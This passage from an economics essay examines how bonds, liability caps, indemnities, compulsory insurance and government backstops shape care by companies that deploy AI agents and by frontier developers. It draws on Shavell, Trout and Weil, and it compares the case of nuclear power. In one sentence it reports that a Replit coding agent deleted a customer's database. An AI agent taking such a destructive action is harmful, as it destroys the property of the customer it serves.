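Here *b* is the claimant's bond, *γ* is the challenger's bond as a fraction of *b*, and *c* is the cost of inspecting the claim. If both bonds are $100 and inspection costs $10, a challenger must be more than 55% sure the claim is false to expect a profit. If both bonds are $10, even a challenger who is certain can't make a profit. Small false claims may therefore go unchallenged unless inspection is very cheap.

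A bond does not make an honest user more careful, because a user with a genuine claim gets the bond back even if they were careless. Leaving the user with part of each loss would help. In the example of the $100 bill, a user who bore more than half of the loss would find it worth a minute to read the details. But users save less time with the agent if they have to check every payment, so it makes more sense to leave them a share of the losses they can easily prevent than of the losses only the operator can prevent.

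## Limited assets, liability caps and indemnities

Bonds, deductibles and damages encourage care by taking money from whoever caused the loss. They have less effect on a company with little money. Such a company is partly shielded from losses even without insurance, and a contract or a law can shield a richer company in the same way.

### A company that cannot pay

Suppose the refund desk's AI agent sends customers' refunds to the wrong accounts. The company then owes those customers $100,000 but has only $40,000 in assets. As before, a $3,000 review cuts the yearly chance of the accident from 10% to 4%. Because the company can't lose more than $40,000, the review saves it an average of only $2,400 a year (6% × $40,000). It skips the review even though it has no insurance.

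Economists call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this changes care and the demand for insurance. In his example, someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one.

A law could require the company to carry full cover, at a premium of $10,000 a year without review and $4,000 with it. The company would then pay for review, which costs $3,000 and would cut its premium by $6,000. It wouldn't buy this cover by choice, because going uninsured costs it an average of $4,000 a year (10% × $40,000), while cover and review together cost $7,000. The law would leave the company $3,000 a year worse off and its customers $6,000 better off, because they would no longer bear the unpaid part of each loss.

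Shavell shows that even a risk-averse owner buys no cover below a critical level of assets. For an owner whose utility is the square root of wealth and who faces a fixed chance *p* of a liability *L*, full cover at a fair premium is worth buying only with assets above *L*/(2 − *p*). With a 10% chance of a $100,000 liability, that threshold is about $52,600.

Whether compulsory insurance makes companies more careful depends on what the insurer can see. The table also includes a company with $60,000 in assets, for which review is worth $3,600 a year without insurance.

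| Company's assets | No insurance | Compulsory full cover, insurer sees the review | Compulsory full cover, insurer can't see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | Skips review | Reviews | Skips review |
| $60,000 | Reviews | Reviews | Skips review |

When the insurer can't see the review, compulsory cover doesn't increase care at the poorer company and eliminates it at the richer one. This matches Shavell's general result that compulsory full cover leads to the right amount of care if insurers observe it and to no care if they don't.

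Even then, compulsory cover can improve the decision whether to use an AI agent at all. Suppose the agent saves the $40,000 company $6,000 a year in wages. Uninsured, the company expects to lose $4,000 a year to accidents, so it uses the agent, although the accidents cause an average of $10,000 in harm a year. A compulsory premium of $10,000 would make it stop. If the insurer could see the review, cover and review together would cost $7,000, which is still more than the agent saves.

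The problem is smaller under a negligence rule. If the company were liable only when it had skipped review, reviewing would remove its whole $4,000 expected cost instead of $2,400 of it. The $40,000 company, like any company with more than $30,000 in assets, would then pay for review without insurance. But this works only if the court can establish whether anyone read the requests.

### Minimum assets or minimum cover

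A government could instead let only companies with enough assets run AI agents. Shavell (2005), *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compares the two kinds of rule. With a minimum of $100,000 in assets, every permitted company would have its own money at stake. But the rule would also ban the company with $40,000 in assets from using an agent that earned it $20,000 a year, even though it could easily afford $7,000 for cover and review.

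Shavell finds that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement if insurers can observe how careful the insured is. If they can't, either may be better, because cover weakens the reason to take care. The familiar effect is that the insurer pays for losses, but the premium also reduces the assets the insured has at stake. In his example, someone with $200,000 faces a $1 million liability and would lose everything with or without $500,000 of cover. After paying a $30,000 premium, they have only $170,000 left to lose and so slightly less reason to be careful.

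Compulsory cover is harder to justify when a company harms only its own customers. Shavell argues that customers take expected harm into account when they buy, so a safer company can charge more. This works only if customers know how safe the product is, but the refund desk's customers can't see its error rate. They also may not have chosen to deal with an AI agent.

The law can also make someone with more assets liable. Courts already hold employers responsible for harm their employees do at work, and Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, suggest that courts could extend this rule to AI agents acting for designers or users, since an agent has no assets to pay damages. A large company could still avoid much of this liability by running its agents through a subsidiary with $40,000 in the bank. Shavell's remedies for this include "piercing the corporate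 veil", in which a court makes a company's owners pay its debts.

Some evidence suggests that these effects are large. According to Trout, studies of environmental damage strongly support the judgment-proof effect, and Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling shows that an insurance mandate can improve outcomes.

### Caps in vendors' contracts

A developer with billions of dollars can limit its losses by contract. OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions, according to Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues.

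Anthropic's cap applies to both parties, according to the clause quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The clause also excludes some categories of loss, including lost profits, goodwill and data. If a fault in the model led an AI agent to delete a customer's database, the customer might therefore recover less than the cap, or nothing.

Suppose the refund company pays its developer $6,000 a year, and their contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. A faulty model update could cause a $100,000 loss. Testing the update before release would cost the developer $200 per customer and cut the chance of that loss by one percentage point. The test is worth $1,000 a year to the company but would save the developer at most $60 in expected damages. Unless the developer fears losing customers, it has no financial reason to run the test.

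The liability cap limits what the developer owes and leaves the rest of the loss with the operator, whose checks do little about faults that only the developer can find. No insurer backs the cap, so nobody inspects the developer on the operator's behalf or charges the developer more when its testing gets worse. The cap also rises with the operator's spending on the model, which may have little to do with the harm an agent can do. An agent that costs little to run can cause a very large loss if it has permission to move money.

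A cap normally binds only the parties to the contract, so an injured stranger can still sue the developer for the full amount. But if the stranger sues only the operator, which has $40,000 in assets, the operator can pay $40,000 of a $100,000 judgment and recover $6,000 from the developer under the cap. Each company then stands to lose much less than the harm.

### Indemnities for copyright claims

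Vendors take on more risk for intellectual property. OpenAI promises in its *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, to indemnify customers who build on its models through the API against third-party claims that using or distributing the models' output infringes the third party's rights. Anthropic announced a similar promise, effective January 2024, to defend customers against copyright claims over authorised use and pay approved settlements or judgments, according to the announcement quoted by Durner in *Anthropic Indemnification*.

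A developer's indemnity against copyright claims protects the operator and puts the loss on the company best able to prevent it. The developer chose the training data and can filter output that copies it, while an operator usually can't tell whether a paragraph resembles someone's book. The developer also has a reason to price this risk into its fees and can monitor the output directly. The indemnity may therefore increase care overall, even though it reduces the operator's.

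OpenAI also withdraws the promise if the customer or its users knew or should have known about the problem. This condition works like an insurer's check after a claim, so an operator that deliberately asks for copies bears the loss.

An indemnity is worth only as much as the vendor can pay. One court ruling about training data could lead thousands of customers to file claims in the same year, while the vendor also faces its own lawsuits. A copyright indemnity also doesn't help an operator whose agent sends money to the wrong account. After a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database, Replit's chief executive publicly promised a refund, but Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues point out that the refund depended on goodwill.

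### Laws that move the loss

Legislators have proposed both increasing and reducing developers' liability for AI losses. The RISE Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in June 2025, would reduce it by protecting developers from some civil suits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their AI, provided the developers publish information about how it works. Professionals would then bear more of the losses, and their malpractice insurers might charge them for the added risk. Developers would pay nothing for the protection, although the published information would help professionals and their insurers judge the risk.

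The AI LEAD Act, introduced that September, would treat AI systems as products and let people harmed by defective ones sue the developers. Developers would then have more reason to test their systems, and liability insurers would have more to cover and so more reason to inspect.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada tried a similar argument in the Moffatt case. The law doesn't protect anyone from liability, but it can't make a company pay damages that it doesn't have the assets to cover.

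### Compulsory cover for frontier developers

The largest AI harms could exceed what even a rich developer can pay. Trout examined developers' finances in mid-2025 to see which could survive a $20 billion judgment, about the most that private insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably have gone bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived, but only by raising money from investors right after a disaster.

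Those figures are out of date. OpenAI's revenue has since grown several times over, though the company still loses large sums. The limit on what insurers can cover matters more, because the catastrophes experts fear could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to Weil and colleagues.

Trout proposes an insurance mandate limited to the few frontier developers and to named catastrophes. Each developer would have to carry at least about $2 billion of cover, without the usual exclusions for harms such as critical infrastructure failure. He would bar pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because a developer insuring itself gets no outside check. He argues that a broad mandate with limits of around $100 million would achieve much less, since it would mostly apply to small risks that policies often cover already.

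Insurers would probably not sell the cover Trout wants unprompted. They told him that a few of them might offer a few hundred million dollars of it for 6% to 10% of the limit each year, but that cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. At 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $200 million a year. He proposes that the developers form a mutual insurer, and that the government threaten to make insurers cover them jointly if the developers don't form one.

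Trout doubts that a lack of assets is the main reason developers take too little care. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. He puts more weight on the race for market share and on founders' overconfidence. If he is right, an insurance mandate would help mainly by bringing in an insurer that can refuse or restrict cover, since the extra money alone would change little.

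Gabriel Weil, a law professor and first author of the 2024 report, puts more weight on limited assets. According to Trout, he prefers cover that starts only after a developer has used up all its own assets. The refund desk example shows why. The company with $60,000 in assets stopped reviewing when it had full cover and its insurer couldn't see the review. If it had to insure only the last $40,000 of a $100,000 loss, at a premium of $1,600, it would still have $58,400 at stake. Review would save it about $3,500 a year, so it would keep reviewing. The victims would receive almost all of what it owed them, and the insurance would hardly make the company less careful.

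No insurance policy is large enough for the worst cases. Weil and colleagues, who include employees of a Japanese car insurer, would therefore also expand punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss, and mention liability for "near miss" scenarios. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets runs a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of a $500 billion catastrophe. The average harm is $500 million a year, but the developer expects to pay only $50 million of it. If a related minor accident has a 1-in-20 chance each year, adding $9 billion to the damages for that accident would add the other $450 million to the developer's expected yearly payments.

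This charges the developer while it can still pay. But a court would have to estimate how close the minor accident came to a catastrophe. If the true risk were 1 in 10,000, the same reasoning would give $900 million.

### Whether anyone can price a catastrophe

Insurers face the same difficulty. A fair annual premium to cover a $2 billion loss is $20 million if the yearly chance of the loss is 1 in 100, and $2 million if it is 1 in 1,000. Ten years without a claim would be likely in both cases, so an insurer would learn little from them about which price was right. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers will struggle to price the risk of individual AI companies, as they did with cyber insurance.

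Trout replies that insurers have coped with catastrophes they knew about, even when the odds were very uncertain, and failed with those they hadn't considered. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while business-interruption insurers took heavy losses because few had expected long lockdowns. Before the September 2001 attacks, American commercial policies usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. After the attacks cost them $32.5 billion, insurers excluded terrorism or raised prices sharply. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

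Insurers now know about the risk of AI catastrophe, so his argument supports trying to price it. But, as with cyber insurance, most of his evidence shows only that insurers stayed profitable. A mandate would improve care only if insurers inspected developers and could refuse to cover those that fell short.

A mandate also affects what happens after a disaster. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe that did about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew cover, as they did for terrorism. They suggest the largest risks may need a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, special liability rules, government backstops and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

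### What nuclear power shows

The American nuclear industry is the main precedent for combining compulsory insurance with a government backstop. Electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. According to Trout, the Act clarified who was liable, required operators to insure, and promised government money for losses above the private cover. Insurers pooled their capacity in the group now called American Nuclear Insurers.

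In 1975 Congress added a second layer. After a major accident at any plant, every operator must pay a share of the losses above the first layer. This gives each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety, but it pays only after an accident. Trout notes that the operators did not set up an effective body to police one another until after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. That plant had liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers when the accident happened.

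The industry then created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades them. The industry's mutual insurer sells cover only to the institute's members and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. The federal regulator also gives the institute leverage over plant owners. Trout describes how the institute once forced out a plant owner's top executives by passing damaging information to the regulator.

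This history is better evidence for inspection than for compulsory cover alone, because nuclear operators also faced an industry inspector and a regulator that could revoke their licences. It suggests that private cover for AI catastrophes may stay small. American Nuclear Insurers has made money for decades, but Trout reports that its maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, has barely risen since 1957.

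### The price of a backstop

The main objection to a government backstop is that it encourages developers to take more risk. Suppose a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $120 billion of harm, and $30 million a year of extra testing would halve that chance. The testing would prevent an average of $60 million of harm a year, so it is worth doing. The table shows how much the testing would save the developer.

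| Developer's position | Testing saves the developer | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion in assets, no backstop | $25 million | No |
| $80 billion in assets, no backstop | $40 million | Yes |
| $80 billion in assets, free backstop above $20 billion | $10 million | No |
| $80 billion in assets, backstop above $20 billion at a price that reflects testing | $60 million | Yes |

A free backstop costs taxpayers money and makes richer developers less careful, though it reduces care less among developers that bankruptcy already shields. A backstop priced to reflect the risk is better than none. Trout suggests that the government could charge such premiums, which would work like a tax on the harm that developers expect others to bear. He gives the American oil spill fund as a counterexample, because it relies mainly on a fixed charge per barrel, regardless of how careful the company is.

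Even without a formal backstop, developers may expect the government to rescue them. Trout calls the resulting carelessness "charity hazard" and thinks it will become more likely as governments come to treat AI as essential to the economy and national security. Help could come as cash, cheap loans, government contracts or emergency services. An explicit backstop with a stated limit and a premium might therefore leave developers bearing more of their own risk than an unstated promise would, as formal deposit insurance seems to have done in Europe.

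A disaster could also bring the opposite response. After Three Mile Island, public anger and new regulation damaged profits across the nuclear industry. A developer that expects this has a reason to be careful that no insurance policy or backstop removes. But that reason is weaker than the total loss suggests, because the developer would share the damage with all its rivals.
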